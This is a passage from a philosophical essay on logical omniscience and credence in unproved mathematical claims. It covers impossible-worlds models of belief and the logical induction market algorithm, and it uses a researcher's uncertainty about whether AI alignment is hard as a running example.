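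The earlier step, from eight worlds to four, can leave her more freedom. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 in each claim. Equal weights on all eight worlds would fit those credences, and her credence in C would rise to 0.75 after she learned what C means. Putting half the weight on world 1 and half on world 8 would fit them just as well, but then her credence in C would stay at 0.5. The rule therefore allows both results.

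### An impossible hard world that nobody has refuted

The table also fits the four-case example. Let A be "L is false", B be "the data are insufficient" and C be "alignment is hard". The researcher's credences in A, B and C are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and she knows that C is true if either A or B is true. Her credence in C lies between 0.5 and 0.9, as it should. Worlds 1, 3, 5 and 8 have weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the same credences she gave to her four cases.

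Now suppose L is a theorem that nobody has proved. Worlds 1 and 3 are then impossible. The researcher violates Probabilism by giving them any credence, but Personal Probabilism allows it until she follows a proof of L and rules them out.

When a pessimist has to change her mind depends on her own reasoning. The story about 7,392 training examples contradicts a theorem from the 1980s. A pessimist who doesn't know the theorem can reasonably give the story some credence, but a colleague who has worked through the proof cannot. The two can therefore have the same evidence about AI systems and disagree about how likely alignment is to be hard, without either being irrational.

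Ruling out a world is risky if the proof might be wrong, because the world's weight becomes 0 and rescaling 0 always gives 0. Anyone who ruled out a hard world because of the first, faulty theorem about prover-estimator debate could not have restored it by rescaling. Pettigrew suggests that reasoning might rule out a world only if that kind of reasoning is reliable, but reliable reasoning sometimes fails too.

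It is safer to leave open the worlds in which a proof contains a mistake. If the pessimist thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a proof is wrong, and would keep her credence of 0.1 in that case, her credence in the supposedly impossible world falls to 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.002. She can raise it again if someone finds an error.

### Whether the repair demands anything

A rule that lets people leave impossible worlds open may be too lenient. Dogramaci makes this objection to a similar theory by Robbie Williams, which uses the worlds that, for the person concerned, might be actual. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a credence of a half, snow a half, and "rain or snow" three quarters. She seems to have broken the rule for adding credences. But one can always reply that she must think it might both rain and snow, so she hasn't broken it. If every apparent violation is just a sign that the person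 leaves another world open, nobody can violate the rule.

Pettigrew answers that Dogramaci has shifted a quantifier. Dogramaci is right that there is no claim that everyone must be certain of, but it doesn't follow that nobody has to be certain of anything. Pettigrew, for example, has taught logic for years and has derived (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p) many times, so he has ruled out every world where it is false. If a lapse left him with a credence of 0.5 in that formula, he would violate the rule.

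The reply works only if something other than the person's credences determines which worlds he has ruled out. Otherwise Dogramaci could treat the 0.5 as a sign that the person has left a world open after all. Dogramaci says that a defender needs such an independent standard, and reports Williams's suggestion that the logic a person accepts could provide it. But then anyone who accepts classical logic and the axioms of arithmetic would again have to be confident of Fermat's Last Theorem. Pettigrew avoids this result by using the reasoning a person has actually done as the standard. He doesn't explain exactly when a piece of reasoning rules out a world, though, so his rule clearly requires something, but it is unclear how much.

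Another problem is that people may fail to draw conclusions from what they know. David Christensen imagines Kelly, who knows that she is near a grizzly cub and that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but doesn't put the two together. If she still leaves open a world in which she is safe, her credences satisfy Personal Probabilism. Skipper and Bjerring call Hacking's principles "extremely weak" for this reason. They cite Ellery Eells, who complained in 1985 that people are rational under Hacking's theory so long as they don't notice their incoherence.

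Pettigrew answers that Kelly is at fault for not thinking. Using a theorem by I. J. Good about the value of information, he argues that people ought to reason whenever they expect the benefit to be worth the effort. Dogramaci instead changes the rule itself, so that a person must be certain of a claim if she is considering it, or ought to be, and is in a position to know that it is true. This applies to Kelly, who ought to be considering whether she is in danger and could find out in one easy step. But nobody is in a position to know Fermat's Last Theorem without a proof, so the rule does not require people without one to be certain of it. Dogramaci also wants rules for the reasoning itself. For example, someone who finds that she is less confident of a conclusion than of a premise that implies it must become more confident of the conclusion or less confident of the premise.

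This usefully distinguishes among people who believe in impossible hard worlds. A pessimist who knows both the learning bound and the story about the 7,392 examples, but has never compared them, has made much the same mistake as Kelly. A pessimist who has never come across the bound has not made that mistake, and neither has one who gives credence to a world that only an undiscovered theorem would rule out.

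Daniel Garber's "local" theory of 1983 demands more of a person than Hacking's does. As Skipper and Bjerring describe it, she has credences only in the sentences that matter to her current problem. The theory treats "hypothesis H entails evidence E" as a sentence without internal structure, so she can be unsure of it and learn it later. Garber wanted to explain how a fact that scientists already know can support a new theory. Einstein, for example, was certain that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory didn't explain, and then found that his own equations implied the shift.

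Suppose a physicist is certain of the shift, E, and assigns probability 0.2 to "H is true and entails E", 0.2 to "H is true but doesn't entail E", 0.1 to "H is false but entails E", and 0.5 to "H is false and doesn't entail E". Her credence in H is 0.4. If she learns that H entails E, only the first and third possibilities remain, so her credence in H rises to 0.2/0.3, or two thirds. A theory of scaling laws could gain support in the same way if someone proved that it implies an exponent researchers had already measured.

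However, Garber's theory still requires people to be certain of every logical truth they can express by combining the chosen sentences with "and", "or" and "not". Eells objected that some of these truths are far too complex for anyone to recognize. Skipper and Bjerring add that people fall short of omniscience because their reasoning resources are limited, not because their language is too small.

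### Certainty as an ideal

Some philosophers would keep probabilism and treat it as an ideal. In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, Smithies (2015) argues that ideal rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about the world. Christensen's example supports this view, because Kelly reasons badly, while her friend Cherry just doesn't know that Kelly is near a cub. Someone who never made Kelly's kind of mistake would be certain of every logical truth, but Cherry could never work out where the bears are by good reasoning alone.

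Smithies accepts that ordinary standards are different. Christensen describes a person who has proved a fairly complex theorem and checked the proof several times, but is still unwilling to bet a house against a nickel that it is correct. If the house is worth $400,000, the bet is good only if the chance of a mistake is below about 1 in 8 million, and few people are that reliable. Smithies says an ideal reasoner would take the bet but a human should refuse it.

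He also denies that people become more rational just by getting their credences closer to the ideal ones. Suppose someone has to judge 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all so complicated that she can do no better than chance. Confidence in the theorems and doubt about the negations would bring her closer to the ideal, but she could get there only by lucky guessing, so the reasonable credence in each is 0.5. Similarly, someone who happens to give an impossible hard world a credence of 0.01 isn't more rational than someone who gives it 0.3, unless she has reasoned better.

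Dogramaci doubts that omniscience is even an ideal of rationality. A person who obeys every rule of good reasoning need not have unlimited speed or memory, just as nobody has a duty to count the jellybeans in every jar. Following Gilbert Harman, he thinks people should avoid cluttering their minds with consequences that don't matter to them. This is a good answer for most theorems but a weaker one for L, because L matters to anyone trying to estimate alignment's difficulty.

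In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, Skipper describes Dr. Smart, a brilliant logician who proves a theorem correctly and then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that probably impaired her logical reasoning while she worked on the proof. Ignoring this would be dogmatic. Skipper argues that she should become less confident even if she is infallible, because her infallibility is an empirical matter and she has evidence against it. On Smithies's view, an ideal Dr. Smart should think that her proof is probably flawed but that the theorem is certainly true. Skipper finds this combination irrational. If he is right, even a reasoner who never makes mistakes can have good grounds for a credence between 0 and 1 in a mathematical claim.

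Pettigrew partly agrees with Smithies. He accepts that a being who could think without spending any time or effort should be logically omniscient, since it would have no excuse for leaving a logical question open. It would still need time and effort to gather evidence about the world. Neither Pettigrew's nor Smithies's account of this ideal helps the researcher much, because under it her credence in L should be 0 or 1, but she has no way to choose between them.

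The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane discussed doubt about mathematics in a 2012 paper, *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* They had earlier proposed ways to measure how incoherent a person's credences are, by comparing the sure loss a bookmaker can impose with the size of the bets. If only logically possible worlds count, the researcher's credence of 0.6 in L exposes her to a sure loss of up to $0.40 on a $1 bet if L is true, and up to $0.60 if it is false.

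Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is also incoherent, but she can find the mistake by adding the two numbers and correct it without looking at the sky. The researcher can be just as sure that 0.6 isn't the credence an omniscient person would have, but she would need a proof or a refutation to know which way to move. Moving to 1 would reduce her possible loss on a $1 bet to nothing if L is true, but raise it to the whole dollar if L is false.

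## Impossible worlds as a model of belief

If L is a theorem, two of the researcher's four cases are impossible, yet she gives them a total credence of 0.4. The betting and accuracy arguments permit this if those cases are personally possible for her. But the arguments don't establish what an impossible case is, or whether a collection of such cases can describe someone who reasons well but not perfectly. Philosophers have worked on both questions since the 1970s, mostly for plain belief, which is easier to model than credence.

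### Belief as truth in every open world

The usual model of belief, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work, is also based on the idea that inquiry rules out worlds. A person believes a sentence if it is true in every world she hasn't ruled out.

However, possible worlds obey logic, so this model implies that everyone is logically omniscient. Anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic, for example, would also believe every theorem that follows from them.

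In 1975 Hintikka suggested adding worlds that "look possible and hence must be admissible as epistemic alternatives", although they are logically impossible. Bjerring and Skipper's *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* builds on this idea. The rule for belief stays the same, but the worlds a person hasn't ruled out may now include one where the axioms are true and a theorem is false, so she can believe the axioms without believing the theorem.

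An impossible world can be a list of sentences. A possible world then corresponds to a list that is consistent and complete, meaning that for every sentence, it contains either that sentence or its negation. An impossible world is a list that contains or implies a contradiction, like a novel with a mistake in its plot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) mentions that Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in his leg in one book and his shoulder in another. Some philosophers hold that impossible worlds are concrete places, but a model of belief doesn't need that assumption.

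Francesco Berto and Mark Jago's 2019 book *Impossible Worlds* also applies the approach to imagination, fiction and reasoning about what would follow if something impossible were true.

### How much logic the worlds obey

One option is to let impossible worlds obey a logic weaker than classical logic. Intuitionistic logic, for example, doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false, and paraconsistent logics don't allow a contradiction to imply everything. Berto calls this the "Australasian stance". Agents modeled this way are no longer omniscient about classical logic, but they are still omniscient about the weaker one. As Bjerring and Skipper point out, the approach also misdescribes reasoners such as a computer program that searches for classical proofs until it runs out of time, since the program does use classical logic but can't carry out enough inferences.

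The weaker logic may not even help with the cases that matter here. Calculating the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π uses nothing that intuitionistic logic rejects. If all the worlds obeyed that logic and the axioms of arithmetic, the digit would have its correct value in every one, and nobody could be unsure of it.

On what Berto calls the "American stance", any combination of sentences can be true at an impossible world. Veikko Rantala described such worlds in 1982. Each sentence gets its truth value independently of the others, so "A and B" can be true while A is false. The philosopher Graham Priest holds that for any two different sentences there is a world where one is true and the other isn't, so the only inference that always works is from A to A.

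These worlds can represent any pattern of beliefs, including those of someone who believes that it is raining and windy but not that it is raining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics see this flexibility as a weakness, because worlds without any logical structure may be no improvement on a bare list of the sentences a person believes.

### Subtle and blatant impossibility

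Most people fall between these extremes. In a letter to Priest, published in 2004, the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he reasons about "subtly impossible situations" and rejects suppositions that lead to blatant impossibilities. Every use of impossible worlds seemed to him to need this distinction, but he added "that's just what I don't understand".

Bjerring's *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* gives examples of blatant and subtle impossibilities. "It rains and it does not rain" is blatantly impossible, since anyone can reject it at once without looking outside. A counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem is subtly impossible, because very few people could refute it by reasoning alone. The hard world in which a learner trains on 7,392 correctly labelled examples and still often fails is also subtly impossible, while a world in which alignment is both hard and not hard is blatantly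 impossible.

Bjerring makes the distinction exact by counting steps. A set of sentences is blatantly inconsistent if it contains a sentence and its negation, or if one use of a standard rule of inference produces such a pair. It is subtly inconsistent if reaching such a pair takes more steps. A moderately competent person never misses a conclusion one step away from what she knows, so she should always rule out a blatantly impossible world.

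A model of such a person seems to need a collection of worlds that meets three conditions:

- It contains some impossible worlds, because she isn't omniscient.
- It contains no partial worlds, meaning worlds that leave some sentence undecided.
- It contains no blatantly impossible worlds, because she would have ruled them out.

Bjerring proved that no collection meets all three.

### The proof

Take any complete world W that isn't blatantly impossible, and consider sentences built with "not" and "if ... then". ("And" and "or" can be defined in terms of these two.)

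1. For every sentence A, W contains exactly one of A and not-A. It contains at least one because W is complete, and it can't contain both because that would be a blatant contradiction.
2. W contains "if A then B" exactly when A is missing or B is present. Suppose W contained the conditional and A but not B. By step 1 it would contain not-B, although B follows from A and the conditional in one step (the rule called modus ponens). Now suppose the conditional were missing even though A was missing or B was present. W would then contain its negation, from which both A and not-B follow in one step. But W contains either not-A or B, so this is a blatant contradiction too.
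3. Call a simple sentence true if W contains it and false otherwise. Steps 1 and 2 match the truth tables for "not" and "if ... then". The tables therefore make each short compound sentence true exactly when W contains it, then each longer one built from those, and so on.
4. One assignment of truth values thus makes everything in W true together, so W is a possible world.

Every complete impossible world is therefore blatantly impossible. The proof covers only propositional logic, but Bjerring expects similar results for stronger logics. He also allows for people who can take several logical steps without effort, since that only makes more contradictions blatant.

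### Where the contradiction comes out

Let P be "the labels are correct", Q "the examples come from the right source" and R "failures are rare". Suppose a story contains P, Q, "if P, then if Q then R" and not-R. The story is only subtly inconsistent, because refuting it takes two uses of modus ponens, one to derive "if Q then R" and another to derive R, which contradicts not-R.

A complete world must also contain either "if Q then R" or its negation, and either one makes the contradiction blatant. If it contains "if Q then R", then Q gives R in one step, which contradicts not-R. If it contains the negation, then P and the long conditional give "if Q then R" in one step, which contradicts the negation.

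The same thing happens in longer arguments. Suppose a proof gets from S<sub>0</sub> to S<sub>100</sub> through 100 links of the form "if S<sub>k</sub> then S<sub>k+1</sub>". A complete world that contains S<sub>0</sub>, all the links and the negation of S<sub>100</sub> must contain one statement in the chain and the negation of the next.

This makes it difficult to model a pessimist's hard worlds as complete worlds. If the model excludes every blatantly impossible world, it excludes every impossible one, so even a pessimist who has never heard of the learning bound must reject the story about the 7,392 examples. If the model includes all impossible worlds, it allows her to believe that alignment is both hard and not hard.

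But a "blatant" contradiction here is one that is easy to see if you look in the right place. A world can break the chain at any of its 100 links, and checking one link doesn't rule out a world that breaks only at another. Each world takes one step to rule out, but ruling out all of them takes 100, as much work as following the proof. So a sensible person may leave some blatantly impossible worlds open because she hasn't yet reached the link where they fail.

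### Leaving things undecided

Bjerring considers partial worlds the most promising way out. A partial world can contain S<sub>0</sub>, all 100 links and the negation of S<sub>100</sub>, while leaving S<sub>1</sub> to S<sub>99</sub> undecided. No single step produces a contradiction, so the world is only subtly impossible.

The drawback is that S<sub>1</sub> is undecided, although it follows at once from S<sub>0</sub> and the first link. It is hard to say how much a world may leave out. Bjerring imagines one that contains only "A and B", so that even A is undecided. A competent person would presumably reject this world as a description of how things might be. But we can't require a world to contain everything that follows from its contents in one step, because it would then have to contain S<sub>1</sub>, then S<sub>2</sub>, and eventually S<sub>100</sub>. Bjerring and Skipper show that a world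 closed under easy inferences is always closed under hard ones too, because a hard inference is a series of easy ones.

The researcher's four cases are best understood as partial worlds. Each specifies whether L is true, whether the data are sufficient and whether alignment is easy, but leaves out every line of any proof of L. That is why nothing looks wrong with the two cases in which L is false. It also means that none of the four is a world in the original sense, with every detail filled in. If "hard world" means a complete description, then a pessimist who gives 0.7 to hard worlds has considered only short descriptions, some of which may have no consistent completion.

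(A method called logical induction uses worlds that only have to be consistent with the theorems proved so far.)

Jago tries to keep the idea that competent people don't miss easy consequences. Anyone who isn't omniscient must miss some, but he argues that it is never determinate which ones, just as nobody can find the exact point in a series of colour samples where red stops. Bjerring and Skipper reply with a simple artificial agent that believes p<sub>1</sub> and a chain of conditionals leading from it to p<sub>2</sub>, p<sub>3</sub> and so on, and can use modus ponens only once. Its only easy consequence is p<sub>2</sub>. The agent isn't omniscient, so it must miss an easy consequence, and it is determinate that this is p<sub>2</sub>. The counterexample works for this agent, though human beliefs may well be vaguer.

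### Counting steps

Bjerring and Skipper instead change what the model has to explain. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is raining. If we ask her whether the streets are wet, she immediately says yes. On their account, she can give this answer without already believing that the streets are wet, as long as she could come to believe it in one step.

Their dynamic model therefore records both what a person believes and what she would believe after up to n steps of reasoning. It allows worlds where any set of sentences is true, even an inconsistent one. When she reasons, she replaces each world she has left open with one that contains everything in the old world and may add sentences that follow from it within n steps. If she would believe p after one step and "if p then q" after two, she would believe q after four, since modus ponens takes one more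 step.

This fits the pessimist quite well. If the contradiction in her hard world is 30 steps away and she can easily take five, she is competent and still leaves that world open. A colleague who remembers the learning bound may be only two steps from the contradiction. The model doesn't determine what a person should do when she finds a contradiction among her beliefs, because Bjerring and Skipper leave that to the choice of rules.

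Soysal (2023) objects in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge* that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty. A person may remember the result of a very long derivation, or fail to find a very short one. If 20 inferences are available at every step, a ten-step proof is one of about 10 trillion sequences. L could have a one-page proof that takes decades to find.

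Soysal also thinks that the woman who answers at once already believed the streets were wet. On a common view, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker shares, believing something means being disposed to act as though it were true. She would have put on boots without any conscious inference, so the belief was already guiding her actions.

### Counting seconds

Soysal's algorithmic model measures time instead. In this model, a person has an internal procedure for answering questions, and she believes a sentence if the procedure would output yes within a few seconds, with the exact limit depending on the context. For example, Ola believes that 38,624 isn't prime, even if she has never thought about that number, because she can see at once that it is even. She doesn't yet believe that 38,629 is prime if working it out would take her three weeks.

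The worlds still open to Ola are the lists that contain every sentence she would quickly accept and none she would quickly reject. Learning still means ruling out worlds, as in Hintikka's model, but her abilities now determine which ones remain. Soysal adds conditions for competent reasoners. For instance, someone who would eventually accept two sentences would also eventually accept "both are true".

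These conditions don't make believers omniscient, because the time needed to accept each claim adds up. Suppose the limit is five seconds, and Ola needs three seconds to accept A and four to accept B. She believes each of them, but if she needs at least seven seconds to accept "A and B", she doesn't believe that yet.

Under this model, a pessimist believes the story about the 7,392 examples is false if she would recognize the contradiction within seconds, but doesn't believe it yet if she would need an afternoon with a textbook. The model needs no assumption about which rules of logic she uses.

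It doesn't get rid of blatantly impossible worlds, though. If the researcher can't quickly accept or reject either L or not-L, her open worlds include one that contains both. She would immediately reject the sentence "L and not-L", but a world can contain two sentences without containing their conjunction. Soysal doesn't think this is clearly a problem, and describes a richer language that would avoid it. It is more awkward for someone who wants to spread credence over worlds, because some of the researcher's 0.6 credence in L could go to worlds where L is also false. Soysal suggests extending the model to credences by having the procedure return numbers from 0 to 1. But the conditions on competence are about yes-or-no answers, so the extended model would need new conditions on which numbers can go together.

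### Propositions that no sentence expresses

*Impossible worlds and partial belief* (Elliott 2017) examines what happens when people spread credence over worlds where any combination of sentences can be true. The credence in a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Suppose someone gives 0.7 to "L and D are both true", 0.5 to L and 0.2 to D. The first claim can't be more likely than either of the others, yet Elliott's method always finds weights that fit such numbers.

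| Sentences true in the world | Weight |
|---|---|
| "L and D are both true", L, D | 0.2 |
| "L and D are both true", L | 0.3 |
| "L and D are both true" | 0.2 |
| None | 0.3 |

Elliott's main objection starts from the usual theory, in which a set of worlds represents a claim, and a person who has a credence in one set also has a credence in the set of all other worlds. If one set contains the worlds where "roses are red" is true, the remaining worlds should represent the claim that roses are not red. But if any combination of sentences can be true in a world, "roses are not red" is true in some of the worlds in the first set and not true in some of the remaining ones, and no other sentence is true in exactly the remaining worlds either.

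So for every set that a sentence expresses, there is at least one that no sentence expresses, and the theory assigns a credence to that one too. It is hard to believe that at least half of anyone's credences concern claims that nobody could state, even if, as Elliott accepts, a few thoughts may be impossible to put into words.

We could remove these sets by requiring "not" and "and" to work normally in every world. But all the other truth-table connectives can be defined from those two, so a person would be infallible about long, complicated inferences. Elliott remarks that this leaves us "fast running out of impossibilities". He would rather keep ordinary probability theory, on the grounds that people may be less incoherent than they seem.

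The objection does little harm to credences over a few named scenarios. The researcher's four cases form 16 sets, and she can describe each using L, D, "and", "or" and "not", because these words work normally in all four cases. For example, the cases in which L isn't true are exactly those in which "L is false" is true. The only impossibility is inside L, whose proof the cases leave out. Elliott's argument applies to models of everything a person thinks, where the worlds have to reflect all her mistakes in logic.

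She does have to handle "and", "or" and "not" correctly for the statements she names. This is easy with two statements, but with 20 there are about a million cases, and she would probably give some of them inconsistent credences.

### Doubt about what a sentence says

Stalnaker avoids impossible worlds. He identifies the proposition a sentence expresses with the set of possible worlds where it is true. All mathematical truths are true in every possible world, so on this view they all express the same proposition, and everyone believes it. But a person can fail to know that a particular sentence expresses it. Someone who is unsure of a theorem is unsure what its words express, and in some possible worlds the same words express something false.

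He combines this with the idea that beliefs come in fragments, each internally consistent. For example, David Christensen's character Kelly might hold her two pieces of knowledge about grizzly cubs in different fragments.

If Stalnaker is right, nobody has ever given credence to an impossible world. The hypothesis would then need rewording, because a proof of L would tell us something about a sentence, not that some world could never have existed.

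Bjerring thinks this strategy has serious problems. For example, someone who wonders whether a remote digit of π is odd seems to know what "odd" and "digit" mean. If she also knows how the meanings of words combine, then what the whole sentence says follows from what she knows, so on the possible-worlds model she should know that too. Stalnaker can answer that she holds these pieces of knowledge in different fragments, but then the fragments explain her ignorance, and doubt about what the words mean adds little to the explanation.

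The researcher's credences raise another difficulty. Suppose L is in fact a theorem. Then in every possible world, alignment is hard exactly when the data are insufficient. She gives a credence of 0.5 to the data being insufficient, but 0.7 to "alignment is hard". On Stalnaker's view, the extra 0.2 has to go to possible worlds where the data are sufficient and alignment is easy, but where the words "alignment is hard" mean something else and happen to be true. This is an odd description of her worry, because she is afraid that training will fail even with sufficient data, and learning what the words mean wouldn't reassure her.

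## Logical induction and probabilities for unproved statements

The models of belief with impossible worlds describe what the researcher may leave open, but they don't tell her what credence to give L. Until she proves or refutes L, Pettigrew's rule allows any credence from 0 to 1, though some seem better than others. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of someone who is almost sure, for no reason, that the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π is a 9. Pettigrew's rule permits this, but few people would trust that person's reasoning.

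A team at MIRI that included Nate Soares designed an algorithm that gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises the probabilities as new proofs become available.

### Why the ideal credences are out of reach

One might hope for a program that simply calculates the credences of a logically omniscient reasoner. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no such program exists. The credences would have to obey the probability axioms and give 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. (The proof takes for granted that these axioms are consistent.)

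No program can calculate such credences to any desired number of decimal places. If one could, it could also go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept each sentence or its negation, always keeping the credence that everything accepted so far is true above 0. At least one choice always works, and calculating more decimal places would eventually reveal one that does. The result would be a consistent set of answers to every question in arithmetic, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a set.

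A program can, however, make a series of guesses for each sentence that eventually settles on a suitable credence, but nobody can tell at any stage how far the latest guess is from the final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues write that this method is useless for "finite beings like us". They suggest using probabilities over impossible worlds instead, with the modest requirement that someone who has learned A and "if A then B" can conclude B. Logical induction also uses impossible worlds, though in an unusual way.

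### A market in sentences

The algorithm runs through an endless series of days, while a separate program prints a growing list of theorems. On day n, the list might contain every theorem that can be proved from the Peano axioms in at most n characters.

Every sentence has a price between $0 and $1 each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.75 represents a credence of 0.75. The buyers and sellers, called traders, are programs. A trader's instructions for day n specify how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. A trader must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to produce its instructions for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader that sells a share it doesn't own must pay $1 if the sentence is true.

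The algorithm values a trader's holdings in every world that is still open. It can't wait for a final result, because many sentences will have no proof or refutation for a long time, and some never will. A world makes each sentence true or false, and it is open if it respects the ordinary meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem printed so far true. Many open worlds are impossible, because they contradict theorems that haven't been printed yet.

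A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, including the cash it has gained or spent, never falls below some fixed amount in any open world but can grow without limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs $0.50, and a trader buys one every day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 by then. Every share is worth $1 from that day on, so the trader gains $0.50 a day forever, and the market fails the criterion.

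A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle, without knowing what they mean. Suppose neither A nor B is provable, but "A or B" is, and a trader buys ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten of B at $0.30, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of the two sentences is true in every open world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

The criterion is a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books. It counts only strategies that an efficient program can carry out, and only if their profits grow without limit. A market can therefore make mistakes for a while. On some early day, "A and B" might cost $0.12 while B alone costs $0.01, even though B is true in every world where "A and B" is true. No weighted average of the open worlds gives those prices, so they violate even Pettigrew's rule. The traders' profits force the prices to become more consistent,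 and the worlds only determine what the traders' holdings are worth.

### Pricing the digits of π

Suppose that each day n, a share in the sentence "the nth digit of π is 7" costs $0.20, and that a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader that sells one share every day takes in $0.20 a day and pays out $1 on one day in ten, so it gains an average of $0.10 a day. If the price were $0.05, a trader could gain an average of $0.05 a day by buying. Neither strategy makes money at $0.10, so the prices must move to $0.10.

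This simple version ignores the delay before the list settles each digit. If the delays keep growing, the trader accumulates unsettled sales. With 50 of them, all 50 digits may be 7s in some open world, which would cost the trader $40. The possible loss grows with the number of unsettled sales, so the value of the trader's holdings would have no lower bound. The trader in the published proof therefore never has more than one share's worth of unsettled trades. It trades less often, but its profits still have no limit.

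The digits also have to be hard to calculate. A computer can find the nth digit of π in time that grows only polynomially with n, so an efficient trader could work out each day's digit before trading. The prices would then have to approach $1 for the 7s and $0 for the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by using digits whose positions are given by the Ackermann function, which grows far faster than 10<sup>n</sup>. Using digit number 10<sup>n</sup> on day n would probably be enough, and the statement for day 100 would then be about the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit.

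The theorem behind the example assumes that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an endless selection of these sentences in which the share of true ones differs from a tenth. If that holds, the price of each day's sentence approaches $0.10. The theorem doesn't prove that the digits of π meet this condition.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

It isn't obvious that any market could meet the criterion, since there are infinitely many efficient traders and each can react to the prices. The algorithm handles them all together:

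1. It goes through all pairs of a program and a time limit, and stops any program that exceeds its limit. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in this sequence. On day n, only the first n traders take part.
2. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a copy with a budget of $b. It scales down the copy's orders so that the copy can't lose more than $b in any open world.
3. It combines all the copies into one large trader, the "trading firm", in which the copy of trader k with budget b has a weight of 2<sup>−k−b</sup>. The weights shrink so quickly that the firm can never lose more than $2 in total. But if any trader could exploit the market, its copy with a large enough budget would bring the firm unlimited profits too.
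4. It looks for prices at which the firm's trades on day n gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars in any world. These amounts add up to less than $1 over all the days, so the firm doesn't exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

The last step works only if suitable prices exist. One could raise the price of everything the firm would buy and lower the price of everything it would sell, keeping each price between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, implies that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only what already costs $1 and sells only what already costs $0, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices close enough to these.

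Brouwer's theorem applies only if the firm's orders change smoothly as prices change. A trader that bought the sentence "this sentence costs less than $0.50 today" at any price below $0.50 and sold it at any other price would leave no stable price. The rules therefore forbid such sudden switches. A trader that changes gradually from buying to selling has some price in between at which it does neither. If there is one such sentence for each day, the prices of these sentences approach $0.50.

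### What the theorems guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion, assuming that the axioms are consistent and that the printed theorems eventually rule out every world that contradicts the axioms.

The price of every sentence converges to a limit, with no further condition. If a price kept moving from below $0.40 to above $0.60 and back, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it when it was high, gaining at least $0.20 per cycle.

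The limits are also coherent, meaning they obey the probability axioms. Theorems have a limit of 1, sentences the axioms refute have a limit of 0, and sentences the axioms leave undecided have limits strictly between the two. If the price of an undecided sentence fell towards 0, a trader with $1 could buy one share for at most $0.50, another for at most $0.25, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar, but it would own more and more shares, each worth $1 in some open world.

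Mercier and colleagues' complaint about endless guessing could be made against the limits taken alone. Coherence in the limit is also fairly easy to achieve for theorems. A program could price every sentence at $0 and change the price to $1 when a proof appeared, and every theorem would then have the right limit. Logical induction is more interesting for the prices it assigns before proofs are found.

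Timely learning means that if a program can write down a sequence of theorems, one for each day, in polynomial time, then the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Nobody can prove this in general, but running the program proves it for any particular input. Even if the run for input n takes until day 2<sup>n</sup>, the price of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" will be close to $1 by day n, once n is large enough. The separate prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" will also add up to nearly $1, although they may not indicate which statement is true. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the way the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough earlier ones.

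The guarantee of calibration is more limited. Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of sentences, each of which the axioms prove or disprove, and the price of the nth sentence on day n is close to $0.80 for infinitely many n. If the share of true sentences among those priced near $0.80 converges, it converges to about 80 percent. If it doesn't converge, it still comes close to 80 percent infinitely often, but it may be far off in between.

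Such swings can happen even when every price is reasonable. Suppose the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on. Each group has its own unpredictable digit, and all its sentences are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. The right price for each sentence is $0.50. But when a group of a million comes out true, it makes up 90 percent of all the sentences so far, so at least 90 percent of the sentences priced at $0.50 have turned out to be true. The average error is sure to shrink to zero only if a trader can learn the outcomes of earlier predictions before the market makes the next one.

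Claims about alignment may well come in groups like this. If many of them depend on L, they will be true or false together, and someone who gave each a credence of 0.6 might look very badly calibrated once L is proved or refuted.

### One sentence on one day

The criterion doesn't determine whether 0.6 is a reasonable credence for the researcher to have in L now, because it requires only that the price eventually approaches the right limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. In their example, every price is $0 on day 23. By the same theorem, a logical inductor could price L at $0.01 for its first billion days, or at $0.99.

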